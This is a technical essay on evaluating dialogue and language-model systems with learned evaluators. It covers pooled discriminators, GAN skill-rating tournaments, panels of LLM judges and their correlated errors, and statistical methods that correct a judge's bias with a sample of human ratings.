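Using a system's worst result across the discriminators has a better mathematical justification than averaging its results. B's discriminator correctly classifies replies 62% of the time when tested on system C, so the total variation distance between C's replies and people's is at least 0.24, even though A's discriminator found no difference. The average has no comparable interpretation. However, the lowest of many results is partly due to chance. With 1,000 test replies, each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the lowest of 30 equally good results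 would be about three points too low on average. Testing on more replies would easily reduce this error.

B and C were also tested by different discriminators, with only A's in common, and C fooled that one more often. The groups might try to correct for how hard each discriminator is to fool, but no single correction fits this table. Results for systems A and B suggest that A's discriminator is nine points harder to fool than B's, but for system C it is 12 points easier.

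Suppose a fourth group enters system D, which writes long, incoherent replies. The first three systems all write short ones, so their discriminators have learned to treat length as a sign of a human author, as the Smart Reply discriminator did. D fools them 52%, 51% and 53% of the time and ranks first under both rules. Only D's own discriminator would identify D's replies as machine-written, and it is excluded from D's score.

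### Four real discriminators

Gao and colleagues tested ATT and the ordinary discriminator alongside two other discriminators, which had also been trained against attackers but without some of ATT's precautions. Although all four came from one laboratory, they make a small pool for testing the two rules. The next table converts their accuracies to fooling rates.

| Source of the replies | Average of four | Worst case |
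|---|---|---|
| Attacker tuned to fool a discriminator | 46.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3, sampling | 44.5% | 37.4% |
| DialoGPT, sampling | 44.2% | 30.5% |
| DialoGPT, greedy search | 28.5% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3, greedy search | 23.3% | 14.3% |
| Repeating a line of the conversation | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The attacker has the best average of any system, though this somewhat overstates its performance because its figures are each discriminator's worst results. It ranks third by the worst-case rule, but only because of ATT, which had trained on such attackers. The other three discriminators had fooling rates of 48% to 65%. Without ATT, the attacker would rank first by both rules, like system D. The worst-case rule therefore protects a pool only if at least one member has learned to recognise the fault.

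Nor does pooling correct the bias towards sampling over search, which all four discriminators showed for both DialoGPT and GPT-3.

### What else a pool would have to solve

A discriminator's accuracy on its own group's system is a poor guide to its strength. If it is right 95% of the time, it may be very good, or the system may be so bad that crude clues are enough to recognise its output. Weighting discriminators by accuracy could therefore give the most influence to the groups with the worst systems. Li and colleagues devised tests with known answers, which would screen out a useless discriminator but wouldn't identify the best one for an unfamiliar system.

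The groups would also need to agree on the kind of conversation. Google trained its discriminator on emails, and Gao and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit. A discriminator trained on Reddit might label a polite email reply as machine-written even if a person wrote it. Each group would probably have to retrain its discriminator on a common set of messages and human replies.

Publishing the discriminators would let every group tune its system to them, so the whole field could overfit even if no single group tuned much. Suppose 100 groups each try ten versions of a system and publish the one that fools the pool most often. Together they have tried 1,000 versions, and in the earlier best-of-n example, choosing from 1,000 raised quality less than half as much as it raised the score. Other groups would then copy the winner's methods, including any that succeed only because of the pool's weaknesses.

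### Tournaments between image generators

No one seems to have built a shared pool of discriminators for dialogue. The closest experiments used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator and a discriminator train against each other. Every GAN therefore has a discriminator that researchers can exchange.

Im, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*, did this with two models at a time. Their Generative Adversarial Metric compares error rates, written $\epsilon$, when each discriminator $D$ judges the other model's generator $G$ and when both judge real test images $x$:

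$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{\epsilon(D_1(G_2))}{\epsilon(D_2(G_1))} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{test}} = \frac{\epsilon(D_1(x))}{\epsilon(D_2(x))}$$

Model 1 wins if $r_{\text{sample}}$ is below 1 and model 2 if it is above 1, provided that $r_{\text{test}}$ is close to 1. Otherwise the result is a tie. The condition on $r_{\text{test}}$ is meant to prevent a model from winning through a better discriminator instead of a better generator. It only partly does so, since two discriminators can do equally well on real images and differ greatly on generated ones.

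Im and colleagues compared generators that build up a picture in one, three or five steps. On small colour photographs, five steps clearly beat three, with a sample ratio of 2.29 and a test ratio of 1.00. For three steps against one, the ratios were 1.001 and 1.28. That is a tie by the stated rule, but they named the three-step model the winner. *CapsuleGAN* (2018) reported ratios of 1.0 and 0.72 on the same collection and called the result a tie. Groups that share a metric need a more exact rule than "close to 1".

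One result from Im and colleagues is encouraging for pooling. They gave their discriminators handwritten digits from DRAW, a different kind of generator. The three-step model's discriminator misclassified only 10.6% of them, and the one-step model's misclassified 34.7%. Discriminators can therefore sometimes detect the output of a generator they never trained against. But Im and colleagues thought DRAW's digits looked very nice, so here too the discriminators did not measure how good the images look to people.

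A follow-up, *Generative Adversarial Parallelization* (2016), reported that the test ratio was often not close to 1, which made the metric hard to apply. It proposed using several discriminators and leaving out any that the generator had trained with. The score is either their average error rate or the "worst" one, which is the highest of any discriminator and therefore the best case for the system. Scoring by the "worst" rate would put C first in the invented table of three.

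In *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018), Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues held larger tournaments. In each match, a discriminator judged a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and every mistake counted as a win for the generator. They then used a rating system from chess to give every generator and discriminator a skill level, so fooling a strong discriminator raised a generator's rating more than fooling a weak one. Including real images prevented a discriminator from earning a high rating by calling everything fake.

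Ratings also make it unnecessary to play every match. When the researchers left out matches between models from very different stages of training, the average win rate stopped being informative, but the ratings still tracked the generator's progress. A new model would need at most two matches for each model already in the pool, one for its generator and one for its discriminator. For a pool of 30 models, that is at most 60 automatic matches, so the number of matches is not a serious obstacle.

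The main tournament ranked six generators of house-number images, using discriminators from three of them. The ranking mostly agreed with an established statistical measure and with the researchers' own impressions. But Olsson and colleagues also found the weakness that system D exploits. A discriminator learns whether an image is more like the real examples or the fake ones, and its training doesn't force it to label an unfamiliar image as fake. The ratings fell only moderately when the researchers covered real house numbers with black rectangles, even when they covered them completely.

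A second difficulty matters more as dialogue systems improve. In a simple test, once a generator became nearly perfect, the discriminators trained alongside it stopped giving useful judgements, even about its earlier, worse versions. Discriminators trained against ten past versions at once did not have this problem. Gao and colleagues later used a similar remedy for ATT.

Olsson and colleagues note that people could enter a tournament as discriminators, which would add some human judgement directly to the pool. Even then, a rating is meaningful only within one tournament, so two laboratories can compare their results only if they use the same set of models.

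### Pools for text

Zhou and Xu (2020), in *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation*, applied skill ratings to dialogue, but with a single comparator model instead of a pool of discriminators. They argued that a discriminator gives too little information, because it can't rank two replies if it classifies both as human. Their comparator takes two replies and labels the first as better, worse or about equal. They trained it to rate human replies above a system's, and a system's replies from late in training above its early ones, then fine-tuned it on some human ratings.

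On conversations about everyday life, the resulting ratings of whole systems had a rank correlation of 0.76 with human scores, compared with 0.49 for a plain discriminator. Without the human ratings, the comparator's correlation was 0.60. Comparing replies therefore helped, but much of the gain came from the human ratings, which discriminators were supposed to make unnecessary. A single comparator also makes every judgement, so its blind spots affect all the comparisons.

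The closest thing to a working pool of discriminators is for text in general. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which many teams submit detectors of AI-written text. In 2025, participants in a partner event, ELOQUENT, supplied texts disguised to defeat the detectors. For most PAN tasks, teams submit software that the organisers can run, and there have been more than 1,100 such submissions since 2012.

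The detectors can be strong. According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), the best one in the 2024 edition scored 96.1 on a scale where guessing gives 50, although it had the easier task of choosing the human text from a pair. PAN is good evidence that many groups can run their discriminators in one place. It does not test the rest of the 2017 proposal, because the competition measures how well the detectors work and does not reward a text for good writing if it defeats them all.

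### What groups share instead

Research groups do share evaluators now, but mainly reward models and judges. Anyone can download an open reward model such as Skywork's and score a new system with it. Public benchmarks built around a judge are just as easy to use. In the original version of Arena-Hard, for example, GPT-4 compared a system's replies with those of another version of GPT-4. Sharing these evaluators avoids the pool's dependence on each group's own system, but when everyone uses the same judge, all their results contain its biases.

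*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of judges from different companies as a remedy. The panel had three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard, the panel's ranking of systems correlated at 0.917 with the ranking by Chatbot Arena's voters, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 also ranked another version of itself second, while the voters ranked it fourth. The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4.

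The improvement is less impressive than the correlations make it look. They are based on a ranking of nine systems, and correspond to the panel putting four of the 36 pairs in the wrong order and GPT-4 six. Haiku alone reached a correlation of 0.883. On one set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders much more than GPT-4 did (kappa 0.763 against 0.627), but telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725. Verga and colleagues had good evidence that three cheap judges could replace an expensive one in 2024, but weaker evidence that their variety was the reason.

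### Does variety protect?

A panel corrects a judge's mistake only if most of the other members don't make the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make the panel members' mistakes more alike.

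Shared errors raise the scores of the systems a judge evaluates. Suppose a judge answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, a system answers 60% correctly, and both are wrong on 15%. If they pick the same wrong answer on a third of the questions both get wrong, the judge marks 60% of the system's answers correct, which matches the system's true accuracy. If they pick the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the judge marks 64% correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

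How much a panel loses can be expressed as a number of independent votes. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

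Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. A panel with just one judge from each family was worth slightly less, at 1.93 votes. On pairs of replies from RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7% and the best single judge scored 95.5%. However, a developer can identify the best judge only by testing all of them on labelled examples.

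A panel of correlated judges can still outperform each of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. In Kohli's study, the gap between within-family and between-family correlations was only about 0.05. Choosing judges from different companies is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

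Adding more judges helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the sentence tasks with 32 judges and found them worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. Which judges were on the panel mattered more than how many. Replacing at most two judges in a panel of the five or seven most accurate raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The accuracy gain is small, and choosing the right swaps required knowing the correct answers.

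A different kind of evaluator may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, another type of judge. Its results do not show whether the cause was similar training or unstated conventions that the human raters had followed. If it was the conventions, adding judges couldn't help, because none of them has the missing information. Kohli points out that some of the correct answers in the RewardBench 2 benchmark came from agreement between language models, so a judge that shares those models' mistakes would get credit for them.

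None of these studies tested a pool of discriminators. Discriminators trained on different systems' replies might make more varied mistakes than judges do. But most groups would now build theirs from one of a few widely used language models, which would reduce that variety.

### Secret or open evaluators

Keeping the pool secret would make it much harder to train a system against it, because reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of replies. A limit on submissions is just as important, because a group could still submit many versions and publish the best, as Arena let developers do.

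Keeping the evaluator secret would do nothing about system D, which passes without any tuning. Releasing it could help, because outsiders could look for faults that it misses. Sai and colleagues found ADEM's weaknesses because they could run it on replies of their own. If nobody but its owners had been able to test ADEM, those weaknesses might have stayed hidden while researchers went on trusting its scores. Other groups also can't reproduce results from a secret evaluator, or check whether it favours its owner's systems.

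Some discriminators can't be published. Google's was trained on private emails, and a network can reveal parts of its training data. Under PAN's arrangement, a group could instead submit its discriminator to organisers who run it and release only the results, although the organisers would need permission to hold the discriminator.

A dialogue pool could combine the two approaches by keeping its current discriminators secret for one round and then publishing them. Outsiders would look for weaknesses in the published set, and the groups would train new discriminators on the latest systems and on whatever the outsiders found. This resembles how ATT learned from successive attackers, but with many groups taking part. The organisers would also have to run older systems against every new set, because a fooling rate of 45% in one year's pool can't be compared with 45% in the next.

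## How much human rating can a learned evaluator save?

Pooling evaluators doesn't remove the errors they share, so a team still needs some human ratings. The team can have an evaluator score every conversation, have people rate a random sample of them, and use those ratings to correct the evaluator's average.

### Correcting the average

Suppose that a judge scores 10,000 conversations with a new assistant and gives them an average of 4.20 out of 5. Raters score a random 500 of these and give them an average of 3.70, while the judge's average for the same 500 is 4.15. The judge is about 0.45 too generous, so the corrected estimate is 4.20 − 0.45 = 3.75. In symbols,

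$$\hat\mu = \bar m_{\text{all}} + (\bar h - \bar m_{\text{rated}})$$

where $\bar m_{\text{all}}$ is the evaluator's average over all the conversations, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m_{\text{rated}}$ are the raters' and the evaluator's averages over the rated ones. However biased the evaluator is, the bias appears in both of its averages and cancels out. The result is 0.05 higher than the raters' own average because the judge scored the sample 0.05 below the full set, a hint that the sample happened to contain slightly worse conversations.

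That hint is worth little if the judge's scores are mostly noise, so statisticians give it a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar m_{\text{all}} - \bar m_{\text{rated}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the evaluator. This method, known as control variates, comes from computer simulation. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applies it to generated text. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general framework for such estimates, with confidence intervals that need no assumptions about the model making the predictions.

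The best weight is $\rho\,\sigma_h/\sigma_m$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores and the $\sigma$ terms are their standard deviations. With $n$ rated conversations out of $M$, the variance of the estimate is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\left[1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)\right]$$

The fraction in front is the variance of the raters' average without machine scores. If machine scores are unlimited, the bracket shrinks to $1-\rho^2$, so $n$ human ratings give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ ratings would alone. For 500 ratings, that is equivalent to about 613 at a correlation of 0.43, like ADEM's, and about 1,390 at 0.8.

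| Correlation | Value of 500 ratings, 1,000 conversations in all | 5,000 in all | 50,000 in all | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 551 | 600 | 612 | 613 |
| 0.60 | 610 | 740 | 777 | 781 |
| 0.80 | 735 | 1,179 | 1,365 | 1,389 |
| 0.95 | 911 | 2,663 | 4,694 | 5,128 |

The weight matters most when the evaluator is poor. If the human and evaluator scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.43, adding the correction with a weight of 1 makes 500 human ratings only as informative as about 439 would be without the evaluator.

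The evaluator's uncorrected average behaves quite differently. If its bias is $b$, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{M}$$

Scoring more conversations reduces the sampling error but not the evaluator's bias. If the bias is 0.1 and the standard deviation of scores is 1, the average of a million machine scores has a typical error of 0.1, the same as the average of 100 human ratings.

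Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured how misleading the uncorrected average can be. They used six sets of machine translations that people had already rated in full, so they knew the true differences between systems. In repeated samples, they kept the human scores for 20 to 200 passages and hid them for another 800. Confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a prompted language model, were very narrow, but they contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

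### The correlation that counts

A learned evaluator helps estimate one system's average rating only if its scores correlate with human ratings across that system's own replies. ADEM's correlation was 0.43 over replies from all sources, but it averaged only 0.145 on single sources left out of its training. If this rank correlation is treated as a Pearson correlation, combining ADEM's scores with 500 human ratings of a new system's replies would estimate the system's average about as precisely as 511 human ratings alone.

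In a comparison of two systems, the saving depends on the correlation between the gap in their human scores on the same message and the gap in their machine scores. Gao and colleagues show that the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of this correlation. An evaluator that adds a point to every reply from one system does no harm, because the correction uses the human ratings to estimate the extra point and remove it. A negative correlation also helps, because the best weight for the machine scores is then negative.

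This correlation can be much lower than the overall correlation. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's correlation was 0.47 overall and 0.27 among replies to the same message, which suggests savings of 22% and 7% respectively.

Giving both systems the same messages is still worthwhile, because using different messages raised the variance of Gao and colleagues' corrected estimates by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. They also warn about small samples, because researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same few ratings. In simulations with small samples, the standard test found nonexistent differences too often. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to measure how large a gap chance alone produces, was more reliable.

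### Noisy ratings

In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions, then combined them with scores from BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and a word-vector formula. This saved only 7% to 13% of the human rating, less than they had hoped. ROUGE's correlation with human judgements of one question-answering system was 0.31. At that correlation, 100 human ratings combined with ROUGE scores are as informative as at most about 111 human ratings alone.

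Weak metrics were only part of the problem. If $\gamma$ is the variance due to disagreement between raters, divided by the variance in true quality, each rating is worth

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

ratings collected without the metric. Here $\rho$ is the correlation with the average verdict of endlessly many raters. For the overall quality of summaries, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could only have doubled the value of a rating. The reason is that a metric can predict what people think on average, but not one rater's lapse of attention. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that perfect metrics would have made each rating worth 2.4 to 7.3, depending on the task, and that noiseless raters with the existing metrics would have made it worth 1.4 to 1.7.

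They reduced the noise by having people edit each summary until it read well and counting the changes. This lowered $\gamma$ to 0.36 but raised the price of a judgement from about $0.15 to $0.40. At those prices, editing costs more than rating for the same precision relative to the spread in quality, unless the metric's correlation is about 0.99.

### A limit for strong systems

Today's judges are much better than ROUGE, but the systems they judge have also improved. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can save at most half of the human ratings if it is no better at judging than the system is at its task.

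Their proof covers replies that are either good or bad. The judge has to agree with the correct verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives a good reply:

$$0.5 \le \text{agreement} \le \text{system's success rate} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le 0.5$$

With a learned evaluator, each human rating counts as $1/(1-\rho^2)$ ratings, which is at most two. The proof assumes that people rate a random sample, and it shows that no unbiased method can do better.

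Suppose that a system gives 1,000 replies, of which 100 are bad, and that the judge is wrong about 100 replies, so it agrees with human raters 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 bad replies and wrongly flags 100 good ones, so half of its flags are false. The squared correlation between its ratings and the human ones is then 0.44, and 500 human ratings with the judge are as useful as 900 without it. If the judge instead misses 50 bad replies and wrongly flags 50 good ones, 500 ratings are only as useful as about 623. Failures become rarer as a system improves, and a judge that makes mistakes as often as the system fails can't estimate the failure rate well.

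High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful. A judge that rated every reply good would also agree 90% of the time here, but it would save no human rating. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate the worse of two systems by 15 percentage points and underrate the better one by 15, which would reverse their ranking if they were less than 30 points apart.

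The limit rises quickly if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can at most quadruple the value of each human rating. Judging may be easier when a reply can be checked against a written list of requirements, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised critic. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no also helps a little.

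In pairwise comparisons, a system's "success rate" is the share of comparisons it wins. This is near 50% for close rivals, so the proof's assumptions don't hold for almost any useful judge, and the saving has to be calculated from the judge's correlation with the human verdicts. If the judge errs equally often in favour of each system, that correlation is about 2a − 1, where a is the proportion of comparisons on which the judge agrees with the human verdict. The next table applies this formula to the 785 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate.

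| Judge's agreement with raters | Correlation | Human comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 785 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 659 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 502 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 400 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 283 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on MT-Bench's most evenly matched pairs of systems, so it would have saved a developer comparing such systems about a sixth of the human ratings. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for each of the six systems on MT-Bench, and it was always less than half. On a multiple-choice test, the saving was more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on how good the judge is in absolute terms.

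The same mathematics applies when a team collects many cheap ratings from crowdworkers and corrects them with a few from experts. In the study of summaries where the two groups' overall scores correlated at 0.068, adding crowdworkers' ratings would have made 500 expert ratings as informative as about 502 expert ratings alone.

### Testing whether a judge may replace a rater

Researchers who need a verdict on every conversation, for instance to label a dataset, can't use a corrected average. They need to know whether a judge is a fair substitute for another human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide this. It recommends at least three human raters, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

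The test leaves out each rater in turn and compares both that person's ratings and the judge's with those of the remaining raters. Suppose three experts rate 100 conversations, and the first is left out. In 80 conversations, the judge's ratings are at least as close to the other two experts' ratings as the first expert's are, and in 86, the first expert's are at least as close as the judge's. These figures add up to more than 100 because ties count for both. The first expert is ahead by 6 percentage points.

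Because the judge is so much cheaper, it wins if the expert's lead is reliably smaller than an allowance, $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowdworkers. Here the lead has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is very probably below 20, and the judge wins against this expert. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

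The researchers ran the test on six language models and ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, though GPT-4o matched the experts' majority 68% of the time. Each expert had judged only about 82 items, so the failure may partly reflect too little data. On a set of replies offering emotional support to queer young people, GPT-4o passed overall. But when the researchers tested ten qualities separately, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on four others, so a judge that is suitable for rating one quality may not be suitable for another. Showing the judge four rated examples helped in most cases, while asking it to reason step by step often made it worse.

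The result depends heavily on the allowance. Almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 30 points, and almost none did when it was below 5. Researchers should therefore choose and justify the allowance before seeing the results. They could also cheat by recruiting careless raters, who are easy to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well their raters agreed with one another.

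Because the test pools all the items, a judge could match the raters closely on most systems, overrate one, and still pass. That system could then be ranked too high. Testing each system's replies separately would catch this, but it needs more ratings.

The original test was designed for data in which the same people rate every item, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's rating, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees about as much as the all-human one. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, language models passed in roughly half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

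### Reusing a correction

Correcting each system separately requires ratings of each system's replies, so it is tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every system. If a judge passes a share $q_1$ of good replies and fails a share $q_0$ of bad ones, and it passes a share $p$ of a system's replies overall, the true share of good replies is

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

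*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals for a bias-corrected estimate and argues that the estimate stays unbiased on new data under a mild assumption about the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that this requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether a reply is good, not on which system wrote it. Much of the evidence on judges and critics goes against this assumption.

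A learned judge can score the worse of two systems higher if that system's bad replies are more convincing. Suppose 70% of system A's replies are good, compared with 65% of system B's. The judge passes 90% of good replies from either system, but it fails 70% of A's bad replies and only 50% of B's. It therefore passes 72% of A's replies and 76% of B's.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really good | 70% | 65% |
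| Replies the judge passes | 72% | 76% |
| After correction with A's error rates | 70% | 77% |

The correction is exactly right for A, but it widens B's false lead from 4 points to almost 7.

Fiedler found a real case of a judge reversing the order of two systems, using answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A Mistral judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared between the two systems put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered estimates, which used labels for each system separately, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. With a judge that poor, a limited set of human labels can't fully correct the estimate.

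*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations still treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb. Fiedler recommends that researchers state whether and how they corrected their scores, how many human labels they used, and whether those labels came from every system. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's error rates for good and bad replies, how much these rates differ between the systems in a comparison, and which sources of random variation the confidence intervals cover. If the judge is poor or uneven, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the formula that gives the most favourable answer.

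### When to collect new ratings

When a better judge appears, researchers can run it on the replies that people have already rated and recalculate the correction, without collecting new ratings.

A new system needs new human ratings, because the old ratings concern other replies and the judge's bias may have changed. So does a new version of the same system, especially if its developers tuned it with the judge's scores. Researchers also need new ratings if they change the question, for example from helpfulness to honesty, or want to know what a different group of people thinks. They need them too if users begin to send different kinds of messages, because the rated conversations are then no longer a random sample of the ones the judge scores.

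A team that tests a new version every week therefore has to pay raters every week. Having people compare versions by chatting with them costs $163,000 a year. A learned judge that agrees with the raters 70% of the time would reduce that to about $137,000.
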